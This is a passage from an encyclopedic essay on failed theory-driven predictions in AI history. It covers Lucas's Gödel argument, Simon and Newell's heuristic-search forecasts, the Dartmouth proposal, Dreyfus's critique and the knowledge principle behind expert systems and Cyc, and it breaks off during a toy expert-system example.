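# Failed theory-driven predictions in the history of AI research

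## What is a theory-driven prediction, and when has one failed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people need intelligence to do, such as proving theorems, holding a conversation or recognising a face. People have made forecasts about AI since the field began in the 1950s. Some predicted machines with general human ability within a generation, while others argued that such machines were impossible or that the methods of the day would never produce them. Many of these forecasters derived their predictions about machines from a theory of what intelligence is or how learning works, and many of those predictions failed. These failures are relevant to a current dispute, because some well-known arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic also start from general claims about intelligence.

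### Two ways of building an intelligent machine

Symbolic AI, the dominant approach until the 1980s, builds intelligence from explicit symbols and hand-written rules for manipulating them. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd described in 1971, had symbols with labels such as "red", "block" and "pick up". Everything it could do in its small simulated world, such as carrying out a typed command to pick up a big red block, depended on rules that a person had written.

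A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes its input as numbers and combines them with the parameters in many small steps of arithmetic to produce an output. Developers train the network instead of writing rules for the task. The training procedure compares the network's output on an example with the output they want, works out how a small change in each parameter would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over many examples. Developers hope the network will then generalise, which means performing correctly on cases that were not in the training data.

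A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to follow instructions, reason or act. Scaling means improving such a system by adding parameters, data and computation, without a new theory of intelligence. One of the oldest disagreements in AI is about whether scaling can make up for a missing idea, and several of the failed predictions arose from it.

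### Theory, trend and judgement

A theory-driven prediction is a forecast derived from a claim about how intelligence or learning works. For example, someone might predict that computers will never translate novels well because translation requires understanding and a computer only shuffles symbols. A trend extrapolation extends a measured series, such as ten years of translation scores, and the forecaster need not explain why the series behaves as it does. Expert judgement rests on experience, and there may be no argument behind it that others could check. An engineer who has worked on translation for decades might predict that computers will translate novels well in fifteen years, based only on a feel for the work.

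Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, developed a finer classification with four types of prediction. They count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including claims that something is impossible. The conservation of energy is a prediction in this sense because it implies that no perpetual-motion machine will ever work.

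| Type | What the forecaster claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines and outcomes | A milestone will come by some date | An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000 |
| Scenarios | If certain conditions hold, an outcome will follow | Human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy will cause mass unemployment |
| Plans | Anyone who carries out this plan will reach the goal | Scanning a human brain and simulating the scan will produce AI |
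| Issues and metastatements | An approach, or the whole field, faces a certain problem or limit | Nobody can build AI without a new understanding of epistemology |

The same paper lists six methods for making predictions: causal models, non-causal models, the outside view, philosophical arguments, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. A causal model derives an outcome from its causes. A non-causal model extends a pattern, such as Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Taking the outside view means expecting a case to turn out like others that look similar. Theory-driven predictions come mostly from causal models and philosophical arguments, and can be any of the four types.

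In practice people mix the methods. An expert may say that AI will arrive once computers reach a certain power, and then use Moore's law to work out the date. As Armstrong and colleagues observe, one still has to trust the expert that this much power is enough. They distinguish "grind", which is applying effort and resources to a problem, from "insight", which is having an idea nobody has had yet. Most forecasts from Moore's law assume that grind is enough. This is a claim about what intelligence requires, so even a forecast that looks like pure trend extrapolation can depend on a theory.

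### Why a failed prediction does not identify the error

A theory of intelligence by itself implies very little about any particular machine. To predict what a machine will do, a forecaster also needs auxiliary assumptions, which often go unstated. Examples are that the machine will work in a certain way, that a certain task requires a certain ability, and that researchers will not find a workaround. The theory T and the assumptions A₁, A₂, … Aₙ together imply a prediction P. If P turns out false, then T or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone is not enough to determine which.

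The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in the early twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with two planets. Newton's mechanics gave the wrong orbit for Uranus. Astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also departed from the calculations, so astronomers again postulated a new planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun, but it did not exist. This time the theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit satisfactorily.

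Auxiliary assumptions also affect how confident a forecaster should be. Suppose someone is certain of a theory and 80 per cent sure of each of five independent assumptions. The chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The event might still happen for some other reason, but the derivation does not justify near-certainty. Stating hidden assumptions therefore tends to make a prediction weaker but more likely to be true.

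A prediction can fail in several ways. The theory may be false, as Newton's theory of gravity was when it mispredicted Mercury's orbit. The theory may survive but an auxiliary assumption may be false, as when astronomers mispredicted Uranus's orbit because they didn't know about Neptune. Or the forecaster may be right about the event and wrong about the date. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 machines would pass for human in a typed conversation about 30 per cent of the time. Machines could not converse fluently until some two decades after that date.

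The remaining possibility is that the predicted result occurs, but in a way the theory did not describe. Someone in 1970 might have predicted that computers would translate once linguists had supplied a complete grammar. Computers now translate, but they do it with neural networks trained on text, and nobody wrote a grammar into them. The predicted outcome occurred, but this does not support the theory. The same event does refute the negative prediction that machines could never translate without a hand-written grammar.

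Of these diagnoses, forecasters prefer a wrong date because it damages them least, and a forecaster who gave no date can go on waiting indefinitely. Blaming an auxiliary assumption is also easy, since there is nearly always one available. Such a repair deserves belief when it leads to something new that other people can check. The proposal of an eighth planet met this test when astronomers found Neptune, but they never found Vulcan.

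### A worked example: Gödel's theorem and the mind

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas derived a limit on all machines from a theorem of logic, the first incompleteness theorem, which Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. For any consistent system F that can do simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "G cannot be proved in F". If F proved G, a contradiction would follow, so if F is consistent, G has no proof in F. This is what G states, so G is true.

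Lucas then argues that a machine has a definite number of parts, and so a definite number of kinds of operation and of initial assumptions. One could write the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules of inference, so that whatever the machine can produce as a truth of arithmetic corresponds to a theorem of some formal system F. The machine cannot produce G, he argues, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. He concludes that the mind can do something the machine cannot, so the machine is not an adequate model of it. He adds that including G among the machine's axioms would not help, because the enlarged machine corresponds to a new system with its own unprovable sentence.

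The standard objection, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that the person has seen only a conditional truth: G is true *if* F is consistent. Raatikainen explains in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments* that, for Lucas's human to beat every machine, they would have to be able to recognise the consistency of every consistent system, however strange or complicated. Someone with this ability could settle Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is false, even a very weak arithmetic can verify a counterexample, so adding the conjecture to that arithmetic would give an inconsistent system, whereas if the conjecture is true the enlarged system is consistent. The same ability would settle every other open problem of this form, which mathematicians plainly cannot do.

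Lucas (2003) replies in *The Gödelian Argument*, a talk he first gave in 1996, that whoever offers a machine as a model of a mind must vouch for its consistency. An inconsistent machine would affirm anything, so it would not model a mind. Once the opponent has vouched for the machine's consistency, Lucas argues, we know that G is true. But the opponent may believe the machine is consistent on inductive grounds, for instance because no contradiction has turned up so far, and our knowledge of G is then no more certain than that belief. Raatikainen concedes that Gödel's results rule out knowing with mathematical certainty both that the mind is equivalent to a particular named system and that this system is consistent, but one can believe that the mind is mechanical without claiming to know this.

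Armstrong and colleagues find a hidden premise in Lucas's argument that matters more for forecasting, namely that a real program on a real machine is more like a logically omniscient agent than like a person. Such an agent would instantly know everything that follows from what it accepts. No human or computer is like this. A program can print a sentence it has not proved, guess, or make a mistake and withdraw it. The rules that fix its operations need not be rules of inference for the sentences it prints. Raatikainen adds the technical point that a Turing machine, the mathematician's idealised computer, corresponds to no particular formal system until someone chooses a code that links its outputs to sentences. Under another code, the same machine may well produce the sentence it supposedly could not.

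According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, Lucas knowingly compared an idealised mind with an idealised machine, and held that the issue is what each could do in principle. He had also considered machines that adopt unproved sentences. If they do so by rule, he argued, the rule becomes part of the system and Gödel's construction applies again; if they do so at random, the result will not look like intelligence. These replies may preserve the philosophical thesis, but the thesis does not imply anything about which tasks an actual program will fail.

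Lucas concedes nearly everything that would matter to a forecaster. He allows that machines may one day simulate any single piece of mind-like behaviour and outdo people in almost every respect, and he admits that the question they must fail is trivial. He even considers a machine so complex that it answers the Gödel question correctly, but he writes that it would then no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act", so no device's performance could prove him wrong.

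Armstrong and colleagues can extract at most one testable claim from Lucas's argument, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI. Large language models can now go through Gödel's proof and state that G is true if F is consistent, which is as much as the human in Lucas's argument can establish for an unfamiliar system. This is only weak evidence against the claim, since reciting a well-known proof is a modest achievement. Lucas also never made this prediction himself, and anyone who extracts a forecast from a philosophical argument can be tempted to pick the version that is easiest to refute. His mathematics was sound, but there were problems with the premises that connect it to computers and people.

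Other impossibility arguments also rule out less than they seem to. Bruce Edmonds drew on the mathematical "no free lunch" theorems to argue that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. That still leaves room for a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

### Selection and hindsight

People quote bold, failed forecasts for decades, while a modest forecast that came true soon sounds like common knowledge and is forgotten. Armstrong and colleagues chose their five case studies for fame, so the cases can help explain how theories fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do. For dated forecasts they had a better source, a database of 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012 (95 of them with timelines) that two researchers had assembled by searching the online literature exhaustively. Nothing comparable seems to exist for theory-driven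 predictions.

Hindsight also distorts how people judge predictions. Once they know how something turned out, they tend to think that it could not have gone otherwise and that everyone should have seen it coming. They also misremember their own forecasts as better than they were. The remedy is to go by the prediction as its author wrote it at the time, ignore later reinterpretations, and ask what a sensible reader could have known then. In 1955 four researchers, some of whom had built working computers, proposed the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name. Ten years later Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, compared the field to alchemy. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the Dartmouth proposal deserved more trust by any reasonable standard of the time, but Dreyfus turned out to be much more accurate.

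That verdict also depends on when it was made. In 2014, they could say that nobody had yet accomplished the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal, one of which was to make machines use language. Large language models have since changed that, at least for language. A prediction that seems to have failed outright in one decade may seem, in the next, to have been wrong only about when or how it would come true.

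We can ask four questions about each case. First, what exactly did the forecaster derive? "This could happen" is a much weaker claim than "this will probably happen", but arguments for the first are often mistaken for arguments for the second. Second, what theory and unstated assumptions did they derive it from? Third, how confident were they, and was that confidence justified given the number of uncertain steps? (Armstrong and colleagues found overconfidence in all five of their cases, including the ones that did well.) Fourth, was the error in the theory, an auxiliary assumption, the date, or the belief that there was only one way to reach the predicted outcome?

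## Why did the founders of AI expect general intelligence within a generation?

The founders of AI made bold forecasts because they had working programs, and two of them also had an explicit theory of thinking. Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist, and Allen Newell, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, believed by 1957 that they understood how people solve problems and could make a computer solve them the same way. That year Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expected the problem of AI to be largely solved within a generation.

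### Thinking as guided search

Simon and Newell held that thinking is a search through possible solutions, guided by heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but can fail. Someone who has lost their keys, for example, starts with the places where they usually leave them instead of searching every part of the house. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *The Research of Allen Newell*, trace Newell's interest in heuristics to the mathematician George Pólya, whose book *How to Solve It* teaches ways to attack mathematical problems. As a first-year physics student, Newell took every class that Pólya taught.

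The first program based on this idea was the Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon wrote with the programmer Cliff Shaw in 1955 and 1956. It looked for proofs in elementary logic by working backwards from the theorem towards statements it could already use, and it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that Newell and Simon submitted a paper to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* with the program as co-author, and the journal rejected it. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) also argued that such a program is a testable theory of human behaviour, because it predicts which problems a person who thinks this way will solve and how long each will take.

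The clearest statement of the theory came later, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975), a lecture given in October 1975 and printed the next year. It defines a problem by a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates. In chess, the test for a win is checkmate, and the rules generate legal moves. But nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves, so a player has to try possibilities and judge them. Because a machine or a person can try only so many, intelligence consists in choosing well what to try next.

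### How the General Problem Solver worked

The General Problem Solver, which the same three men developed from about 1957, made these choices by means-ends analysis. This means looking for differences between the present situation and the goal, and picking an action that reduces one of them. In simplified form, the procedure is:

1. Compare the current state with the goal. If they match, stop.
2. Choose one of the differences and look up an operation that reduces differences of that kind.
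3. If the operation applies to the current state, carry it out and go back to step 1.
4. If it does not apply, set a new goal, which is to reach a state where it does apply, and use the same procedure on that goal.
5. If nothing helps, return to an earlier state and try something else.

Newell and Simon illustrate means-ends analysis with a simple equation, such as 5X + 3 = 2X + 12. The goal is an equation of the form "X = a number". Suppose the program starts with the unwanted 5 in front of X. Division would remove it, but suppose the program may divide only when the equation has the form aX = b. Reaching that form becomes the new goal. The program subtracts 2X from both sides to remove the unwanted 2X on the right, which gives 3X + 3 = 12. It then subtracts 3 from both sides to remove the unwanted 3 on the left, which gives 3X = 9. Now it can divide, and it gets X = 3.

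None of the five steps is specific to algebra. A programmer can replace the equations with formulas of logic, or with the positions in a puzzle, and run the same procedure. This is why its inventors called the program general. They had taken many of its mechanisms from records of people thinking aloud while solving problems. This encouraged the inference that, since people use means-ends analysis and can tackle almost any kind of problem, a computer that uses it could eventually do so too. But for each new subject a person still had to supply the states, the operations and the table that matched operations to differences.

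### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In the 1975 lecture, Newell and Simon turned this view into a general hypothesis about intelligence. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine containing symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions, which are structures made of symbols. The machine has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use it to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. The system must also be able to interpret expressions that designate its own processes, by carrying out those processes. General-purpose computers come very close to meeting this definition.

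Newell and Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "sufficient" they meant that one can organise any large enough symbol system to show intelligence of human scope. By "necessary" they meant that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out to be a symbol system. A second hypothesis added that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search. They regarded both hypotheses as empirical claims that could be false. They also said that the idea of a physical symbol system had reached essentially its final form by the mid-1950s, so it is fair to treat that idea as part of the theory behind the early forecasts.

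Neither hypothesis implies a date. If symbol systems are sufficient, then some program on some computer would be intelligent, but the computer might have to be enormous and the program might take centuries to find. A forecast of ten or twenty years also requires assuming that the mechanisms that worked for logic puzzles are most of what other tasks require, and that progress will continue at the pace of the first few years.

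Newell and Simon argued that symbol systems were necessary for intelligence partly because nobody had a specific competing theory. They considered the main schools of psychology and found that none could explain in detail how a system might perform a complex task. Neural networks have since become a serious competitor. They run on ordinary computers, so they do not refute the claim that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence. They cast more doubt on the claim of necessity, since nobody puts symbols for "red" or "block" into a network's parameters. Researchers might still find something like symbols inside trained networks. One could also count every program as a symbol system because it runs on a computer, but then the hypothesis would tell us almost nothing about how intelligence works.

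### The Dartmouth proposal

The Dartmouth proposal was more modest than its reputation. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that people can, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They asked for ten people and two months to study how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only humans could solve, and improve themselves. They thought the group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems in a summer, but they did not promise to solve any of them.

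The founders conceded that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was their own inability to write programs that took full advantage of these machines. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the IBM 701, a leading computer of the time, had 73,728 bits of memory. Expecting AI on such a machine meant assuming that most of the human brain's processing is unnecessary for intelligence.

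Minsky had not entirely given up this assumption in 1961. In a panel discussion that year, quoted by Muehlhauser (2016), he doubted that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but thought it possible. A smartphone from 2015 does arithmetic about 2.9 million times faster than an IBM 704, and today's large language models need far more computation than a phone can provide. A cleverer program might need less, but nobody has found one that would run on a computer comparable to the 704.

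The four aims look more reasonable in 2026 than they did to Armstrong and colleagues in 2014. Large language models use language and solve many problems that only people could solve before, including some research problems in mathematics. They also help engineers write the code for their successors, although people still direct that work. Researchers disagree about whether the models form abstractions the way people do.

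All this took about seventy years. Developers specified a training procedure that found the parameters, rather than describing each feature of intelligence precisely. The finished list of parameters could be called a precise description, but nobody had it in advance and nobody can read it as an explanation of language or reasoning. The conjecture may therefore be true "in principle", as the Dartmouth proposal put it, and still have been a poor guide to how long the work would take. The proposal did include "neuron nets" among its topics, so it was not limited to symbolic methods.

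### Four predictions for 1967

Simon made his most specific forecasts in an after-dinner address to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, which he and Newell published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). He said that some machines could already think, learn and create, and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He based his four ten-year predictions on existing programs and the speed of research, so the dates came from a judgement about pace, not from the theory of heuristic search.

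| Prediction for 1967 | What happened | Method |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997 | Very fast search on special hardware, with chess knowledge from human experts |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Missed. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem from the 1930s. Systems that use large language models have since proved other new results | Symbolic search in 1996, later neural networks, often with software that checks the proofs |
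| A computer will write music that critics find aesthetically valuable | No clear date. In the 1990s David Cope's program imitated Bach well enough to deceive listeners, and neural networks now generate whole songs | Recombining pieces of existing scores, later training on recordings |
| Most psychological theories will be computer programs or statements about them | Missed. Computational theories spread through cognitive psychology in the 1970s, but most of psychology never took this form | Psychologists became familiar with computers in their own laboratories |

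Simon did warn his audience that successful examples were "still very few". One program could tell a letter O from a letter A, another played fair checkers, and the Logic Theorist proved theorems already in a textbook. The prediction about mathematics was thus a jump from re-proving elementary theorems to finding important new ones.

The psychological prediction depended on how quickly Simon's colleagues adopted his ideas. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder was sympathetic to the new approach, still ran no simulations of thinking in 1969. Its computer was in use for 83 hours in an average week in 1965–66, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Simon later agreed that psychologists were slow to accept the theory because they were not used to computers.

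The chess prediction came true thirty years late, by a method that Simon and Newell had come to doubt. In 1975 they wrote that experience had made brute-force search look much less promising for chess than it had at the beginning, although they knew of no theoretical reason it could not work. Deep Blue, which fulfilled the prediction, examined about 200 million positions a second. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat a leading conventional chess program while examining about a thousandth as many positions a second as its opponent. It could win with so few because a neural network directed its search to promising moves. This is closer to the selective search that Newell and Simon had in mind, but AlphaZero learned which moves to examine by playing against itself.

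The founders also saw skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence. Early researchers believed that anyone who understood great chess would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour, according to a 1983 history by Feigenbaum and McCorduck that Muehlhauser cites. This turned out to be false. A computer did beat the world champion, as predicted, but that computer, Deep Blue, could only play chess.

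Richard Bellman, a mathematician known for his work on optimisation, challenged the address at the time in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*. He began with the rule that forecasters should never make negative predictions. He considered it irresponsible to describe machines as thinking, learning and creating without carefully defining those words. Simon and Newell answered that they meant exactly what the words mean for humans. This made their claim bolder but no easier to test, because there was no agreed test for human thinking or creativity either.

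### What Simon and Minsky meant

People often quote Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser argues that the surrounding passage makes it less clear that Simon meant human-level AI. Simon was discussing the division of labour between people and machines, and expected it to follow comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party does what it is relatively best at. If a machine is fifty times as productive as a person at clerical work but only twice as productive at gardening, it can make sense for the machine to do the clerical work and the person to do the gardening. Simon thought people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving some unstructured problems, and providing face-to-face services.

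The context shows that Simon did not expect machines to take every job by 1980. But as the gardening example shows, comparative advantage can leave people with jobs even if machines can do everything, and Simon stated his technological claim separately from his economic one. Taken at face value, the technological claim was badly wrong, because in 1980 no machine could do the work of a cleaner, a nurse or a translator.

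Minsky was more cautious in 1961, when he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within our lifetime. By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". A generation is usually 25 to 30 years, which puts his deadline in the 1990s. By then computers could play superb chess, but they could not hold an ordinary conversation or describe what was happening in a photograph.

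A still bolder quotation is probably not authentic. In November 1970 *Life* magazine printed an article by Brad Darrach that quotes Minsky as predicting, within three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". According to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky vehemently denied the quotation and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, the robot that the article was about, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also misspells Shakey's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach claimed that Shakey could travel about the moon for months with no direction from Earth, but it could barely get down a straight corridor.

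Minsky later said that his real view matched John McCarthy's joke that an intelligent system would take four to four hundred years to build. The earliest endorsement of this line that Muehlhauser could find is from 1981, so it is weak evidence of what Minsky believed in 1970. His optimistic 1967 book is better evidence of his views at the time.

### How common was the optimism?

The best evidence is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Asked when computers would reach adult human intelligence, 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said between 20 and 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50 years (percentages are rounded). Only about a quarter agreed with the founders' timetable, but 59 per cent expected human-level machines by 2022. Whether they were right depends on how human-level intelligence is defined, which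 people still dispute.

The survey is a limited measure of early opinion. By 1972 researchers had had several disappointments, and researchers in 1960 may have been more hopeful. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. Muehlhauser knows of no comparable survey until 2005, and he notes that most early AI publications do not mention how fast the field would progress. Sceptics may have had less reason to write about the subject.

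Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, was sceptical. He wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came at all. He also thought that really good translation would require a program to have some primitive notion of meaning, which could take considerable time and innovation. In 1961, Minsky bet that a computer would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Shannon's colleague John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

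### Why success on small problems did not carry over

The number of sequences a program must search grows exponentially with how far ahead it looks. If each state leads to B new states and the program looks D steps ahead, it must consider about B^D sequences. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking four moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, gives 35⁴, or about 1.5 million sequences. Looking eight moves ahead gives about 2.25 trillion. At this rate, a computer a thousand times faster can look only about two moves further in the same time.

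Heuristics reduce the number of branches a program has to search. A program that considers only the six most promising moves in each position examines about 1.7 million sequences to look eight moves ahead, roughly as many as a full search examines to look four moves ahead. But the number still grows exponentially with depth, and the program will miss a winning move if its heuristics discard it. Newell and Simon admitted in 1975 that selectivity usually only postpones the explosion. Their algebra example avoids it completely because each step has only one sensible option, so B equals 1, but few real problems are like this.

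Newell and Simon also knew by then that grandmasters seldom examine more than a hundred branches. Research suggested that a chess master recognises about 50,000 patterns on the board and knows what to do about them. This undermined the hope that a few general mechanisms would be nearly enough, since most of a master's skill seemed to be knowledge of chess. So in the 1970s AI researchers turned to expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules.

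A deeper problem was that the General Problem Solver started from a description of the problem that a person had already worked out. Newell and Simon discuss a puzzle that shows how much the description can matter. A chessboard is missing two diagonally opposite corner squares. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover the remaining 62? A program that tried every arrangement could take an extremely long time to find that none works. Once someone thinks of counting colours, the answer is obviously no. The two missing squares have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and every domino covers one of each.

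Some problems require a search for a good way to represent them, and the theory gave little guidance on how to find one. Newell and Simon called the subject "largely unexplored territory". Most problems at work also lack the clear test of success that the theory requires. In 1957 Simon gave the example of an executive drafting a sick-leave policy, who has no equivalent of checkmate by which to judge success. Programs had succeeded on problems that came with a good representation and a clear test, and the founders treated this as progress on problems in general.

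They were also wrong about which tasks are hard. Computers in the 1950s did calculations that only highly trained people could do, so it seemed reasonable to think that understanding a simple English sentence would be easier. Armstrong and colleagues give this as one reason the Dartmouth proposal was plausible at the time. But the order is often reversed. Abstract reasoning can take very little computation, while seeing and moving take a great deal, a discovery now known as Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He argued that perception and movement improved through hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so we find them easy and do not notice how complicated they are.

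Simon partly anticipated this when he expected people to keep their advantage in rough physical environments. By 1975 he and Newell could report programs that played chess like a competent amateur, but none that came close to humans at seeing, understanding speech or moving around a real room. Neural networks have since made computers good at recognising speech and images, but robots that do housework in an unfamiliar home are still much less reliable than programs that write or calculate.

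These difficulties did not show up in small demonstrations, which left out most of what makes the world hard to deal with. SHRDLU could talk about blocks because its world contained little besides blocks, and nobody could extend it to ordinary conversation by adding a few more rules. Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and found it in a state of "explosive growth". He recalled that a few years later the methods did not seem to work on larger problems.

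Funders had begun to draw similar conclusions. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that machine translation of general scientific text did not exist and was not likely soon, and the US government cancelled its support for the work. In 1973 a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities.

Newell and Simon wrote in 1975 that the main limits on progress had been modest resources and the large amount of programming each new task required, and that no limit to their hypothesis had yet become apparent. They were right that resources mattered, since the later successes needed enormous amounts of computation. But those successes came mostly from learning, in areas where decades of work on hand-written rules had produced much weaker results. More money in 1960 might have brought better chess programs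 sooner, but it is much less clear that it would have produced general intelligence by the route the founders had in mind.

### Dreyfus's rival theory

Hubert Dreyfus thought the theory of thinking was wrong from the start. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND, and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people do not usually think by searching through explicit possibilities. A good chess player first senses that one part of the board is important, without being able to list the reasons, and only then calculates particular moves. Dreyfus drew on phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies how things appear in experience. In his view, people find themselves in situations that already make sense to them, without having to piece them together from separate facts.

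Dreyfus had a strong argument about language. "It's cold in here" can be a complaint, a request to shut the window, or praise for a wine cellar. A programmer can write a rule for each context, but the machine then needs another rule to recognise which context it is in. The clues to the context may also be ambiguous, so that rule will need further rules, with no obvious place to stop. Dreyfus argued that people avoid this regress because they have bodies and needs and live in a world they share with others.

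Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's 1965 report to be weak, but concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers hardly replied to it and often misrepresented it when they did. Armstrong and colleagues are similarly impressed by what Dreyfus wrote about ambiguity, context and the unconscious processes involved in recognising objects. Dreyfus had also noticed that early success in the field repeatedly led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties. This pattern was a reason to distrust the founders' predicted dates, even for someone who did not accept his philosophy.

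But Dreyfus also inferred a limit on computers. He wrote that "the boundary may be near", that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to think about non-digital ones. Muehlhauser defends him by noting that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one running symbolic programs. Armstrong and colleagues reply that the 1965 text strongly suggests a bound on AI progress, whatever Dreyfus said later. His call for non-digital machines supports their reading, since he would have called for a different kind of program if he had objected only to symbolic ones.

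The unstated assumption is that a digital machine that works by rules must have rules about its subject. A large language model follows exact rules of arithmetic, but none of these rules is about windows or wine cellars. Training on vast amounts of text has adjusted its parameters so that the rest of the conversation affects how it responds to "It's cold in here". Even if Dreyfus is right that nobody can write down the rules for using context, a digital computer could still use it. Lucas's argument about Gödel's theorem had a similar gap, because it did not distinguish the rules that run a machine from the rules it appears to reason by.

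Shannon shared many of Dreyfus's doubts but came closer to predicting what happened. In 1961 he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer whose individual components had no simple, describable function. This fairly describes a neural network, except that neural networks turned out to run as software on ordinary digital computers. Shannon did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells within a decade or two, and he was right.

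In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues could already cite computer chess, passable translation and a program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as evidence against Dreyfus's limit. The evidence is much stronger in 2026, because language models can handle ambiguity and context in ordinary conversation, the abilities on which he had based his argument. They still make mistakes that a person would not make, but it is no longer plausible to claim that digital machines are close to a limit. The models' success also supports his criticism of symbolic AI, since developers got this far only after they stopped trying to write the rules of language by hand.

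The success of language models is harder to reconcile with Dreyfus's view that understanding depends on having a body and needs, because the models have neither. His defenders can reply that the models only imitate understanding, or that they get their sense of a situation from the writing of people who do have bodies. The second reply may well be true, but defenders who make it concede that a machine can get from text much of what Dreyfus thought it could get only by living in the world.

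## Why did hand-entered knowledge not produce common sense?

Newell and Simon had looked for general methods of search, but Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, came to think that a program's competence depends mostly on how much knowledge it has about its subject. The expert systems that AI researchers turned to in the 1970s were based on this theory. Douglas Lenat extended it to common sense. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project in which staff would enter by hand the everyday knowledge that people share. He expected that after about ten years Cyc would have enough knowledge to learn the rest mainly by reading. He worked on Cyc until he died in August 2023, but it never reached that point.

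### The knowledge principle

The central claim of Lenat and Feigenbaum's *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) was the knowledge principle, which holds that a system performs a difficult task well primarily because of its specific knowledge of that task, including facts, concepts, methods and rules of thumb. They argued that only a small part of this knowledge carries over to other fields without losing most of its power. They thought researchers already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough, so the bottleneck was lack of knowledge.

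Their main example was Dendral, a program that works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. On one typical problem, geometry alone allowed about 42.9 million structures. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut this to 14.7 million, and further chemical knowledge cut it to just over a million. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance, a way of probing molecules with magnetic fields, then left a single candidate. The example shows how knowledge can replace an enormous search, though it slightly overstates the case for the theory because the last step also needed a new kind of measurement.

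### How an expert system reasons

A toy expert system for skin diseases might have these two if-then rules:

1. If the patient has reddish spots and the spots do not itch, the rash is of type M.
2. If the rash is of type M and the patient is more than a year old, the diagnosis is measles.

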